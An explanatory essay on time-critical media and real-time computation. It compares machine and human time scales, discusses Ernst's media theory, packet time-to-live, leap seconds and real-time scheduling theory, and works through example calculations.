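# Time-critical media and real-time computation: AI systems at speeds beyond human perception

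## Durations in machines and in human perception

Time-critical media are technical systems, such as television, radar and computers, whose operations depend on exact timing. Real-time computation is processing that has to meet a deadline set by events outside the computer, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car. Media theorists have mostly studied the first and engineers the second, but both face the problem that a computer often finishes acting before a person can notice that anything has happened. Nobody sees a processor add two numbers, or a car's software choose between braking and steering. People learn of it afterwards, from instruments, logs, calculations or physical damage. How serious this is depends on the length of the intervals, which differ by factors of millions.

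### Clock cycles, latency and throughput

A processor keeps its parts in step with a clock signal, an electrical pulse that rises and falls at a steady rate. The circuits change state on the pulse, so one cycle is the processor's basic unit of time. A one-gigahertz clock completes a billion cycles a second, or one every nanosecond (a billionth of a second). A person who presses a button as soon as a light comes on needs about 200 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). In that time the clock gets through

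0.2 seconds × 1,000,000,000 cycles per second = 200,000,000 cycles.

One gigahertz is slow for a current processor, but cycle count is only a rough guide to how much a machine gets done. Many operations take several cycles, and fetching a number from main memory can take hundreds.

Speed can mean latency, the time between an input and the response to it, or throughput, the amount of work completed per unit of time. A ferry that takes an hour to carry 300 cars across a strait has a latency of one hour and a throughput of 300 cars an hour. A bigger ferry that crosses in the same time has a higher throughput but the same latency. Similarly, an AI model can be slow to start writing but write quickly once it has started.

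Distance also adds delay. *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020) gives the speed of signals in computers as around 10⁸ metres per second, or about ten centimetres per nanosecond. Household devices cycle more slowly. Fluorescent lamps on a 50-hertz supply flicker 100 times a second, according to *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light*, and *Methodological Problems With Online Concussion Testing* reports that most computer screens refresh 60 times a second. A high-definition video stream carries about 5 million bits a second (Zimmer, The New York Times, 2024). In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) collected timings for people, ranging from single nerve fibres to world records in memory sports.

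| Duration | In a machine | In a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | One cycle of a one-gigahertz clock | Nothing noticeable |
| 1 microsecond | 1,000 cycles; a signal travels about 100 metres | Nothing noticeable |
| 1 millisecond | 1 million cycles | The margin within which one optic nerve fibre signals a visual feature |
| 10 milliseconds | A fluorescent lamp flickers once | Two clicks this far apart sound separate |
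| 17 milliseconds | A 60-hertz screen refreshes once | Two flashes this far apart still look simultaneous |
| 100 milliseconds | 100 million cycles | An expert typist strikes one key |
| 200 milliseconds | 200 million cycles | A person presses a button on seeing a light |
| 1 second | A video stream delivers 5 million bits | An expert typist writes two words |
| About 10 seconds | The stream delivers 50 million bits | A record holder takes in the order of a shuffled pack of cards (12.74 seconds) |
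| 1 minute | The stream delivers 300 million bits | An expert typist writes 120 words |

### What people can and cannot tell apart

To find the shortest interval a person can notice, an experimenter presents two brief stimuli a short time apart and asks whether they came together. The threshold is the gap at which people answer "together" half the time. *Event timing in human vision* gives thresholds of 2 to 3 milliseconds for two clicks played to separate ears, 20 to 30 for touch, and 50 to 60 for vision. For a flash paired with a beep, the threshold can exceed 100 milliseconds. Judging which stimulus came first is harder. Experimenters usually set the threshold for this task at the gap where people are right 75 per cent of the time. For sounds, it is about 20 milliseconds for trained listeners and up to 60 for untrained ones. At a gap of 10 milliseconds, a listener can therefore hear two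 clicks without knowing which came first.

The shortest silent gap people can detect also depends on the kind of sound. According to *Perceiving temporal structure within and between the senses*, it is 2 to 3 milliseconds in clicks or noise but 6 to 17 milliseconds in pure tones, with lower tones requiring longer gaps. *The perceived present* cites a survey by White of many such experiments, in which thresholds ranged from under 1 millisecond to over 100 with no obvious peak. This suggests that the brain doesn't sample the world at one fixed rate, as a film camera does, because we would then expect the thresholds to cluster.

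Flicker fusion is another test of the eye. As *Assessing the Relationship Between the Flicker Test and Cognitive Performance* explains, the experimenter speeds up a flickering light until it looks steady, then slows a steady-looking one until the flicker returns, and in some studies averages the two results. *Assessing Critical Flicker Fusion Frequency* puts the normal adult value at 35 to 40 hertz (cycles per second). *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* puts it at 50 to 90 hertz, and cites reports of visible flicker at 500 hertz, which some researchers attribute to rapid eye movements. The light's brightness, colour, size and position on the retina all affect the result, which also varies between people. In *The speed of sight* (2024), Haarlem, O’Connell and colleagues found healthy participants who differed by roughly 30 hertz.

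Even at 40 hertz, a cycle lasts only 25 milliseconds, about half the gap that two flashes need before they stop looking simultaneous. The two limits differ because it is easier to notice that a light is unsteady than to pick out two events. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* lists flicker limits for other animals from 6.7 hertz for the cane toad to 400 hertz for the black fire beetle, which can probably see flicker in an office lamp that looks steady to people.

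Simple reaction time is the shortest time a person needs to respond to a stimulus when there is only one signal and one possible response. Choosing between responses takes longer. Francis Galton measured simple reaction time in the nineteenth century and reported less than 190 milliseconds for young people responding to something they saw. Recent large studies have found slower reactions. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) attribute part of the difference to delays in the computers that ran the tests. In *The Victorians were still faster than us*, Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015) think that people have slowed down, though they raise Galton's average to about 208 milliseconds because he kept only the fastest of three attempts.

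Equipment delays can distort measurements of human reaction time. In the experiments in *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*, a gaming mouse and a fairly fast monitor still added 18 milliseconds, and other devices can add 40 or more. The standard deviation between people was only 28 milliseconds, so a slow screen can make a quick person look slow. The figure of 200 milliseconds is therefore best treated as approximate.

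The longest of these durations is the few seconds that people feel as "now". The evidence for it is indirect. *Motor Reproduction of Time Interval Depends on Internal Temporal Cues* reports that people asked to reproduce an interval, for example by holding down a key for as long as a tone lasted, do so accurately up to about 3 seconds and increasingly undershoot after that. Calling those 3 seconds the felt present is an interpretation of the result, but it is at least plausible for speech. *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations* gives an average of 330 milliseconds per syllable, so 3 seconds hold about nine syllables, the length of a short sentence.

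Human perception has no single threshold. The word "microtemporal" describes intervals too short for a person to perceive two events as separate, so it is exact only for a given sense and task. A nanosecond is below every limit on the list. Ten milliseconds is below the eye's limit for separating two flashes but well above the ear's limit for separating two clicks.

### Ten bits per second

Reaction time is a latency. Zheng and Meister instead estimated the throughput of human behaviour, at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They count the different actions a person could have carried out in a given time, leaving out variations that make no difference to the task, and express that range in bits. The method goes back to the 1950s, when Hick and Fitts first applied information theory to human performance,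 as *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts.

Their main example is a typist who copies English at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typed English carries only about one bit per character, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that most letters add little information. Typists rely on this predictability and type much more slowly when the characters are random. The force of a keystroke doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Ten bits per second is equivalent to choosing one of about 1,000 possibilities every second.

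To test whether the fingers are the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister considered people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, since they inspect the cube before they move it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, so the rate for inspection alone was 65 ÷ 5.5, or about 12 bits per second. The rate is about 18 for memorising a pack of cards, about 5 for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. "About 10 bits per second" is thus an order of magnitude, with a tenfold spread between tasks. That spread hardly matters for Zheng and Meister's question of why the senses take in around a billion bits per second, a hundred million times more than behaviour seems to use, but it would matter a good deal for estimating how many machine decisions one person can check in an hour.

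Critics object mainly that the count leaves out unconscious processing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer that the unconscious signals for standing, walking or recovering from a trip would produce "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. Zheng and Meister do discuss unconscious processing, but their example is about learning from what one sees. They calculate that kittens raised among vertical stripes acquired only about two bits from the experience. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on how much information it takes to stay upright.

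Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure but narrows its meaning. When a skilled solver turns one face of a cube, the choice of turn counts towards the rate, but the grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch do not. In conversation, a few words can call up much that both speakers already know, but only the words count. For Jiang, the 10 bits measure "the slowest and most compressed part of the full system", and whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the head is an open empirical question. The estimate holds up best as a limit on deliberate, reportable choice, which is what a person uses to supervise a machine.

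Zheng and Meister call machines a "species" that operates at much higher rates than humans. They expect that once the last human driver has retired, engineers will rebuild roads for machines that think at kilobits per second, and people will have to keep off them as snails should keep off the highway. The rates alone don't support this conclusion, because a controller that makes more choices per second doesn't necessarily make better ones.

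### How nerves and reactions became measurable

Most of these numbers were unknown before the nineteenth century, because no one could time events inside the body. In 1850 the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz stimulated a frog's nerve at two distances from the muscle and compared the delays before the muscle twitched. From the difference he calculated the speed of the nerve signal, a few tens of metres per second. This is much slower than electricity in a wire, and it meant that sensation and movement take measurable time. The clockmaker Matthäus Hipp built a chronoscope, an electrically controlled clock that could time intervals to about a thousandth of a second. Later in the century Wilhelm Wundt routinely studied reaction times in his psychological laboratory in Leipzig, using a telegraphic device connected to a chronograph to record the delay between a signal and a person's response.

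The electric spark had long stood for the instantaneous. In the middle of the nineteenth century, Berend Wilhelm Feddersen used a rotating mirror to spread a spark's light out in space and found that the spark was a rapid oscillation. In *The Delayed Present*, Ernst treats this experiment, along with Hipp's chronoscope, as a turning point after which researchers studied time in ever smaller intervals.

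Wolfgang Ernst, who taught at the Humboldt University in Berlin, belongs to German media theory, the school that produced the idea of time-critical media. It formed in the 1980s around the literary scholar Friedrich Kittler, who argued that the technical workings of a medium, more than its content, determine what people can record, perceive and know. Ernst's branch, media archaeology, studies devices while they are running, and so pays close attention to processes that depend on exact timing. His essay *Time-Criticality* argues that only the nineteenth-century instruments made it possible to analyse such processes, including the travel time of signals in human nerves. Volmar and Stine (2021), in *Media Infrastructures and the Politics of Digital Time*, take up his approach and write of real-time applications whose operations lie "below the threshold of human perception". This is safe to say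 of a processor's cycles, but the single threshold is a simplification, as the experiments on clicks and flashes show. Ernst also holds that humans and machines "radically differ" in how they produce time. His own history complicates this claim, because the first microtemporal signals that Helmholtz and Hipp's instruments revealed were in nerves, and people can no more notice the millisecond timing of their own nerve fibres than they can many events in a machine.

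## What makes a medium time-critical

Wolfgang Ernst calls a process time-critical when it fails if the timing is wrong, even if the right signals come in the right order. His examples in *Time-Criticality* include just-in-time manufacturing, where parts reach the factory as workers need them, and anti-aircraft fire in the Second World War. A shell took several seconds to climb to a bomber's height, so gunners had to aim at where the aircraft would be by then, and a shell that got there two seconds late missed.

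Neither example is microtemporal, since anyone can perceive a delay of several seconds, and factory deliveries run on a scale of hours. Conversely, many events are too short to notice but can vary in timing without causing problems. A pocket calculator, for example, is just as useful whether it takes one millisecond or five to add two numbers. Ernst mostly writes about processes that are both very fast and exactly timed, so readers can easily take "microtemporal" and "time-critical" to mean the same thing.

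### The decisive moment

Ernst traces the idea to kairos, the Greek word for the right or decisive moment, as distinct from chronos, the continuous time that a clock can measure. In his view, time-critical processes belong to kairos because they depend on an impulse at a given instant, while durations and stories belong to chronos. He finds the same pattern in the computer's "interrupt", a signal that makes the processor pause its current task to handle a key press or an arriving message.

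The comparison with kairos is limited, because a person has to recognise the right moment, and it may never come again. The moments that matter in a television set or a processor recur thousands or billions of times a second, on a schedule that an engineer fixed beforehand, which looks more like chronos divided into very small intervals. Ernst also names an ancestor in aesthetics, Lessing's "pregnant moment" of 1766, the one instant of an action that a painter or sculptor should choose to show. But a badly chosen moment only makes a statue dull, whereas a mistimed signal can stop a television or processor from working.

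In Ernst's term *zeitkritisch* ("time-critical"), "critical" means what it means in "critical moment". The term can be misunderstood because, in everyday German, a *zeitkritisch* novel is one that criticises the times its author lives in. In *Ernst on Time-Critical Media*, a short interview published by the media theorist Jussi Parikka, Ernst says that his term is not a critique of contemporary politics or ethics. This definition is reasonable, but Ernst's critics disagree with him about whether the timing of machines can in fact be kept apart from politics.

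The term spread through *Zeitkritische Medien* ("Time-Critical Media"), a collection of essays that Axel Volmar edited in 2009. Parikka's post about the book, *Time-Critical Media*, places it in Ernst's department and describes its method as opening up machines step by step, from the way a screen stores a picture to the noise on a telephone line. The book's first text is by the nineteenth-century naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer, who supposed that people take in about ten moments a second and asked what they would see at other rates. As Volmar and Stine retell it, a person with a thousand moments a second would see a waterfall almost standing still and could follow a bullet, while a person with one moment a day would see the sun as a glowing ring. Von Baer was making a point about observers, who differ in what is too fast for them to see. Whether a process is time-critical doesn't depend on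 who observes it.

### Time-based media

Theatre and film also unfold in time, and critics often call them time-based. Ernst traces time-based media back to recited poetry, and his working notes, *On Time-Criticality*, distinguish them from time-critical media. Order and duration matter in a time-based work, but the exact timing can vary. A performance of *Hamlet* can last three hours or four, and an actor can wait two extra seconds before a line without ruining the play.

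Ernst counts film as time-based, which suits the story and the editing, but the projector is time-critical. It has to hold each frame still while light passes through, then advance the strip while a shutter blocks the light, usually 24 times a second. If the shutter and the strip fall out of sync, the picture smears. The distinction therefore works better for the levels of a medium than for whole media.

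Ernst uses "time-critical" inconsistently when he writes about sound. He writes that sound was time-critical as long as it died away at once, and stopped being so when Edison's phonograph made it repeatable. Here the term means "fleeting", which isn't his definition. By his definition, the phonograph made timing stricter, because a cylinder that turns 6 per cent too fast plays the music about a semitone sharp.

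He also claims more broadly that technical media exist as media "only in operation", with the current on. A radio stops being a medium when it is switched off, whereas a closed book still holds its whole text for someone to read years later. Writing became time-critical, on this account, only when telegraphers turned it into electrical pulses. In Morse code, a short pulse is an E and a long pulse is a T, so the two letters differ only in how long the current lasts.

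Ernst's example is the earliest known recording of a television programme, a BBC revue of April 1933 that an amateur captured on an aluminium disc. The picture has only 30 lines, and the dancers are barely recognisable in a printed still, but viewers see people dancing when the images run. This is good evidence that a still leaves something out, but weaker evidence that exact timing matters, because the dancers would remain recognisable if the recording ran a little slow.

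### Television, memory, books and chess

Television fits the definition best at a level that viewers never see. A transmitter sends the brightness of a scene point by point along one line, then along the next, and the receiver has to begin each line when the transmitter does. In the 625-line system long used in Europe, each line took 64 microseconds, and the beam in the picture tube drew about 312 lines on each pass down the screen. Suppose a receiver ran one part in a thousand slow and had no signal to correct it. Each line would slip by 0.1 per cent of its length against the one before, and by the bottom of the screen the slip would come to

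312 lines × 0.1 per cent ≈ 31 per cent of a line.

If a television receiver scanned lines at a slightly different rate from the transmitter, an upright lamp post would lean across about a third of the picture. Every brightness value would arrive in the right order, but the image would be ruined. To prevent this, the transmitter sent a short synchronising pulse at the start of every line.

Some early computers stored numbers as sound in tubes of mercury called delay lines. A crystal at one end turned electrical pulses into sound pulses, which travelled down the tube. At the other end, a circuit turned them back into electricity, restored their shape and sent them round again. Sound moves through mercury at about 1,450 metres a second, so a tube 1.45 metres long held each pulse for a millisecond. With one pulse every microsecond, the tube held 1,000 bits. Because the bits kept moving, the machine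 had to wait for the one it wanted to reach the end of the tube, and if it read one microsecond late, it got the neighbouring bit. The wait could last up to a millisecond, and Ernst recounts that delay lines proved too slow for Whirlwind, an early computer for the US Air Force that had to respond to events as they happened. Its engineers used electrostatic storage tubes instead.

Ernst sees memory of this kind as an activity, not a store. Morten Riis, in a 2012 dissertation on machine music that Ernst reprints in part, points out that this isn't true of all machine memory. Punch cards and rotating cylinders keep their contents without renewal, much as books do. Present-day computers contain both kinds. Their main memory loses its charge and needs rewriting many times a second, while the flash memory in a phone keeps its data for years without power. Riis's objection shows that not all digital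 storage is time-critical, but the delay line is still a sound example.

A printed book is clearly not time-critical. The order of the letters matters, but the reader can stop in the middle of a word and resume ten years later. Even a tide table, which loses its usefulness once it is out of date, can be printed and read without exact timing.

A chess program is time-critical only when the game is timed. If it runs out of time, it loses, even if it has found a winning move. Without a clock, it can take a minute or a week over a move, and the move is equally good. The same program can play both games, and only the rules differ. Generalising from cases like this, Volmar and Stine argue that what an algorithm can do, whether it is playing chess, recognising faces or driving a car, largely depends on how many calculations fit into the "critical time window". This is true of tasks with a deadline,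 but it would be misleading for chess without a clock, where more speed shortens the wait but doesn't make any new move possible.

Inside the machine, however, timing is exact in both games. In Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, steps have no duration, but a switch in a physical circuit needs a short interval to change from zero to one, during which it is neither. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called this interval the "time of non-reality". Chip designers have to make each clock cycle long enough for the switches to settle, or the next circuit reads a wrong value. Ernst accounts for this by distinguishing internal time-criticality, in the workings of the device, from external time-criticality, in its setting, so the chess program without a clock is time-critical only internally.

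The internal sense of "time-critical" applies to practically every running processor, so it can't be used to distinguish one digital device from another. The external sense can, but it applies to a task with a deadline, so the same machine may be time-critical one hour and not the next. A "time-critical medium" is then shorthand for a medium that people mostly use for such tasks, or one that cannot work at all unless its parts stay synchronized.

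### The lifetime of a data packet

Ernst's main example from the internet is a number called "time to live". The sending software splits data into packets and writes this number into each packet's header. Each router that passes the packet from one network to the next lowers the number, and if it reaches zero before the packet arrives, the router discards the packet. Ernst reads the number as a lifespan in seconds. He concludes that "media time is not endless" and calls "time to die" a signature of the information age. He repeated the passage in his chapter for the 2021 volume edited by Volmar and Stine.

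The name "time to live" and the original rule support him. The 1981 internet standard, quoted by Skinner (2019) in *RFC Errata*, gives the field's unit as seconds. But it also requires every module that handles a packet to subtract at least one, even if it needs less than a second, so the number is "only" an upper bound on the packet's lifetime. Routers usually need far less than a second, so in practice they count hops, the steps from one router to the next. The later standard for routers, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time to Live (TTL)*, calls the field "effectively a hop count limit".

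Programmers had noticed this much earlier. Natalie (1985), in *Time to live values for IP networks*, wrote on a discussion list that his gateways subtracted one from a packet's time-to-live value when it came in and one when it went out. An older program had subtracted five each time, which he found "a little excessive". Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, recalled in 2020 that the implementations he knew had treated the value as a hop count. In reply, Touch (2020), in *TTL [was Exterior Gateway Protocol]*, noted that the rule still required a router to subtract more if it held a packet for several seconds, but that such long queues were rare. IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, dropped "time" from the field's name. According to GNU's *TTL details*, part of the manual for a common network program, users should expect each router to subtract exactly one.

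The difference is large. Imagine two badly configured routers that keep sending a packet back and forth, with one millisecond for each hop. A packet that starts with the value 60 survives for

60 hops × 1 millisecond = 60 milliseconds,

a thousandth of the 60 seconds that Ernst's reading would give it. On slower links the same packet would last longer, with the same number of hops.

The example is partly right, since a packet's existence is limited for good reasons. According to the standard for internet hosts in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Time-to-Live*, the field serves to end loops like the one above and to limit the lifetime of the data segments sent by TCP, the protocol for reliable delivery. The second function does concern time. TCP numbers its data and eventually reuses the numbers, so a very old segment that arrived late could be mistaken for a new one. But a hop count guards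 against this only indirectly, and it doesn't need exact timing. By Ernst's own definition, the packet's "lifespan" is therefore not time-critical.

He mentions a better example in the same passage, the lowest level of the network, where a receiver turns voltages or light into zeros and ones. On a link that carries a billion bits a second, one at a time, each bit lasts a nanosecond, and a receiver that samples the signal half a nanosecond too early or too late may catch the change between two bits. An internet telephone call is time-critical in the external sense, because a packet of speech is useless if it arrives after its place in the sentence has passed, however many hops it had left.

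### Do machines have a time of their own?

Ernst also holds that technical systems produce a time of their own (*Eigenzeit*). He starts with the mechanical clock of the late Middle Ages. Its key part, the escapement, repeatedly stops and releases a toothed wheel, which divides the fall of a weight into equal beats. Benedictine monks wanted the clock so they could pray at regular hours, but its beat doesn't depend on that purpose. In the 1930s the quartz clock went further and, as Ernst puts it, "emancipated" technical timing from the sun and stars. Computers that run Unix or its descendants count seconds from the start of 1970 and give every day exactly 86,400 of them, regardless of changes in the Earth's rotation.

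In his notes, he concludes more generally that technologies, once running, operate regardless of the culture that produced them, even if that culture influenced their design. He also notes that the basic layout of today's computers goes back to a machine for hydrogen-bomb calculations. In the 2021 chapter he even writes that "there can be no infrastructuring of temporal orders". On this view, machines carry out timed operations and people afterwards form an idea of "time" from them, while cables, standards and institutions don't organise time.

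Volmar and Stine, who published that chapter, take nearly the opposite view in their introduction. They see machine timing as something companies, states and engineers settle among themselves, and write of a "politics of microtime". This politics concerns film frame rates, the number of lines in a television picture, the refresh rates of screens and the 60-hertz frequency of the North American power grid. All of these lie at or below the limits of perception, and each had to be agreed before different firms' equipment could work together. The introduction also cites Nicole Starosielski's research on undersea cables, where the speed of the network depends on the routines and safe passage of the people who keep the cables running.

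It also brings in Sarah Sharma's ethnography of business travellers. Sharma found that a "fast" life is a luxury that relies on a service industry whose workers have to fit their bodies and hours to other people's schedules. Faster service for one person can mean more waiting for another. Ernst could accept this claim about how time is distributed among people without changing his account of oscillators. But it counts against treating the pace of machines as a condition that everybody shares, as he does when he writes that technical own time shapes "the collective perception of time".

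Isabell Otto's chapter in the same volume offers a more direct test, because it concerns a case where a technical time and an older one collided. Official world time, known as UTC, runs on atomic clocks. The Earth's rotation is less regular, and Otto gives the average solar day as about 2 milliseconds longer than 86,400 atomic seconds. At that rate the clocks get ahead of the Earth by a full second in

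1 second ÷ 0.002 seconds per day = 500 days.

Since 1972, timekeepers have therefore added a leap second whenever needed to keep the difference below 0.9 seconds. The last minute of such a day has 61 seconds, but a computer that allows only 86,400 seconds a day cannot represent the extra one. A common solution is to repeat a second, so two events a second apart can carry the same time stamp. Otto quotes an expert at NIST, the American standards institute, who expected its servers to answer about 150,000 requests during the repeated second. At the leap second of 2005, some of Google's computer clusters stopped accepting work. Google then "smeared" later leap seconds, adding a few milliseconds at a time over a day, so its clocks deliberately disagreed with official time for hours.

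Otto concludes that there is no single "true" time behind these arrangements, only several orders of time that digital networks force into contact, and that a standard presented as universal is an exercise of power. She supports this with Whitehead's reading of relativity. That support is weak here because leap seconds come from the Earth's uneven rotation, and anyone with the published list can convert between the two scales by adding whole seconds. Relativity becomes a practical problem on the Moon, where clocks run at a different rate. For this reason, the BIPM's *Projets de résolution*, the official draft resolutions for an October 2026 conference on measurement, propose separate work on a lunar time scale.

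Her expectation that any settlement would be a negotiated one has held up better. The member states of the treaty on units of measurement voted at that conference, in Versailles, to end the leap second in its present form. 罗 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, that the permitted difference between UTC and time measured by the Earth's rotation will rise from 0.9 seconds to 3,600 seconds on 20 May 2027, which should keep UTC free of adjustments for centuries. Timekeepers had added 27 leap seconds by the time of the vote, and recent changes in the Earth's rotation meant they might also have had to remove one, which nobody had ever tried. The draft resolution justifies the change by the needs of transport, energy, telecommunications and space projects. It adds that clocks in many countries already differ from solar time by more than an hour because of time zones and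 summer time.

This partly supports Ernst's view. The trouble arose because atomic clocks and computers keep a steady count that the Earth's rotation doesn't match, and civil time was changed to follow the machines. But the count alone didn't settle the matter. Governments postponed the decision for years, then chose the limit of an hour and a starting date that happens to be World Metrology Day. Ernst's statement that nobody can build an infrastructure for time doesn't fit this process, unless "time" means something other than what clocks show and timetables use.

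A milder version of own time holds that physics limits the rhythms a device can have and people choose among them for their own purposes. This is compatible with nearly everything his critics describe. The quartz crystal in an ordinary wristwatch vibrates 32,768 times a second, and its size, shape and stiffness determine that rate, whoever wears the watch. But manufacturers cut it to that size because 32,768 is 2¹⁵, so a simple circuit can halve the frequency fifteen times to produce one pulse a second, the unit people already used. They can't choose just any rhythm. Engineers could not have saved the delay line, for example, by making sound travel faster through mercury.

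Running machines are also only partly indifferent to their surroundings. A watch may tick for years without attention, but a television receiver needs the transmitter's pulses to stay in sync, and computers on a network regularly correct their clocks against servers that somebody maintains. The more machines have to work together, the less each can keep its own time. The definition of "time-critical" also leaves room for people, because a process can "succeed" only by some standard, and people can set that standard. In the timed chess game, the processor runs exactly as it would in an untimed one, but the program loses when its time runs out because the players agreed to use a clock.

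## What "real time" means in engineering and in media theory

In engineering, a real-time system must produce correct results by a deadline. A chess program that has to move before its clock runs out is one example. *Real-Time Computing* (Shin and Ramanathan, 1994) uses the example of anti-lock brakes. A program reads the pressure on the brake pedal and the speed of each wheel, and adjusts the brake valves if a wheel has locked. If the command reaches the valves after the car has begun to spin, the system has failed, even if its calculation was correct.

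The software engineer Phillip Laplante, writing in ACM Queue, traces the term "real time" to Whirlwind, which began in 1947 as a flight simulator for the US Navy. A simulator has to respond while the pilot is still flying the manoeuvre, whereas a computer processing a batch of payroll records can deliver them whenever it finishes. Laplante quotes a 1967 textbook by James Martin, which defines a real-time system as one that returns results "sufficiently quickly to affect the functioning of the environment at that time". The definition gives no number of seconds because the required speed depends on the environment.

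### Hard and soft deadlines

Engineers classify deadlines by what happens when a system misses one. A deadline is hard if a miss can be catastrophic, as with brakes. It is soft if a late result is still useful but loses value with time, as when a web page takes four seconds to load instead of one. Shin and Ramanathan add firm deadlines, after which a result is useless but little harm follows, as with a late packet of speech in an internet phone call.

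Deadlines come from the application. In Shin and Ramanathan's example of an air-defence system, the whole system has 15 seconds from detecting an incoming missile to destroying it. It must engage an interceptor within 5 seconds of detection and launch it within another half a second, which leaves

15 − 5 − 0.5 = 9.5 seconds

for the interceptor's flight. The engineers then divide each of these limits among smaller tasks. Identifying the missile, for instance, may take only 0.2 seconds.

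### Why average speed is not enough

Stankovic (1988), in *Misconceptions about real-time computing*, tried to correct common errors about the field, the best known being that real-time computing means fast computing. Stankovic, Son and Hansson (1999), in *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases*, explain that the goal of fast computing is to lower the average response time of a set of jobs, while the goal of real-time computing is to meet each job's deadline. Buttazzo (2011), in *Hard Real-Time Computing Systems*, still found serious misconceptions among researchers, developers and managers.

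Suppose a machine needs an answer within 10 milliseconds, a hundred times a second. One controller always takes 8 milliseconds, so it meets every deadline. Another takes 2 milliseconds in 99 cases out of 100 and 50 milliseconds in the other. It averages about 2.5 milliseconds but misses a deadline about once a second.

Ordinary processors are prone to such occasional delays because their designers aim for good average speed. A cache, for example, is a small, fast memory for data the processor has recently used. A program runs quickly when the data it needs is in the cache, but has to wait when it isn't. Shin and Ramanathan report that builders of real-time systems try to avoid caches for this reason, but that this is hard with off-the-shelf chips. Builders also can't always determine a program's true worst-case running time, so they assume one from tests and simulations, and on rare occasions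 the program exceeds it.

The order of the work matters too. Shin and Ramanathan compare two ways of dividing six tasks between two processors. One schedule finishes everything after 26 units of time and the other after 31, but only the slower one is acceptable, because the faster one misses a task's deadline at 16 units.

A faster processor can cause a missed deadline, as the University of Connecticut's *Introduction to Real-Time Systems* (2019) warns. A processor that cannot interrupt a job once it has started might be busy until millisecond 5, with a 10-millisecond job waiting. At 4.5 milliseconds an urgent job arrives that needs 2 milliseconds and is due at 10. The processor runs the urgent job next and finishes it at 7. A processor that is 25 per cent faster would finish the first job at 4, before the urgent one arrives, and start the long job. The long job would take 8 milliseconds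 and occupy the processor until 12, so the urgent job would miss its deadline.

Stankovic, Son and Hansson point out that a sensor reading is also valid only for a limited period, and that a program that uses an obsolete reading is wrong however fast it runs. If a program controls a chemical process by temperature and pressure, the two readings must also come from nearly the same moment, or the calculation makes little sense.

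Speed still matters. In *An important fact about real time computing* (2000), Yodaiken, a developer of a real-time version of Linux, agreed that scheduling is about deadlines but added that shorter delays make more applications possible. His system could guarantee timing to within about 15 microseconds, while a competitor's could guarantee it only to within milliseconds, and he thought only his was fit for robotics.

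### How much work one processor can promise

When several tasks share a processor, each may meet its deadline alone but miss it when the others interrupt. Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, calculated how much work is safe. In their model, task number *i* makes a request at regular intervals of length Tᵢ, needs at most Cᵢ of processor time for each request, and has to finish before its next request. The fraction Cᵢ/Tᵢ is therefore the share of the processor that the task uses. Tasks that recur more often have priority and can interrupt the others. If there are *n* tasks and U is the sum of their shares, all of them will meet every deadline provided that

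U = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

For three tasks, the limit is

3 × (2^(1/3) − 1) ≈ 3 × 0.26 = 0.78.

Suppose the computer in a robot arm corrects the motors every 10 milliseconds, which takes 3 milliseconds. It also reads a camera every 25 milliseconds, which takes 5, and updates its plan every 50, which takes 10. Then

U = 3/10 + 5/25 + 10/50 = 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7.

This is below 0.78, so the arm will never miss a deadline, even when all three requests come at once. The trade-off is that the processor sits idle 30 per cent of the time.

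With fixed priorities, the safe limit on processor use is below 100 per cent because a task can be interrupted too close to its deadline to finish. For example, a frequent task might need 4 milliseconds in every 10 and a rarer, lower-priority one 7 in every 14, which together use 90 per cent of the processor. If both start at zero, the frequent task runs until 4 and the rarer one from 4 to 10. The frequent task then runs again until 14, so the rarer task reaches its deadline with 1 millisecond of work left. As the number of tasks grows, the safe limit falls towards 69 per cent. Liu and Layland showed that a scheduler which always runs the task with the nearest deadline can use the whole processor.

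A set of tasks above the limit may still meet its deadlines. If planning in the robot arm took 15 milliseconds, U would be 0.8, but the plan would be ready after 37 milliseconds at worst, before its deadline at 50. Florida State University's *Real Time Systems* describes the condition as sufficient but not necessary.

The result also rests on simplifying assumptions, such as regular requests and tasks that never wait for each other. TU Dresden's *Real-Time Scheduling* (2026) still teaches the method, and assumes that interrupting a task takes practically no time. Laplante recalls that Liu caused an uproar at a NATO meeting in 1992 by announcing that there were "no useful results in optimal realtime scheduling". Laplante took him to mean that the theories needed too many constraints to be much use in practice. The bound is a sound theorem, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the run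 times that engineers put into it.

### Storing events in order to rearrange them

Friedrich Kittler approached real time through recording. His 1990 essay, published in English as *Real Time Analysis, Time Axis Manipulation* (Kittler, 2017), is about what people can do with a sequence of events once they have stored it. A spoken sentence disappears as it sounds, so a listener can't easily reorder its parts. To rearrange events, someone has to lay them out in space. Kittler calls the rearrangement "time axis manipulation".

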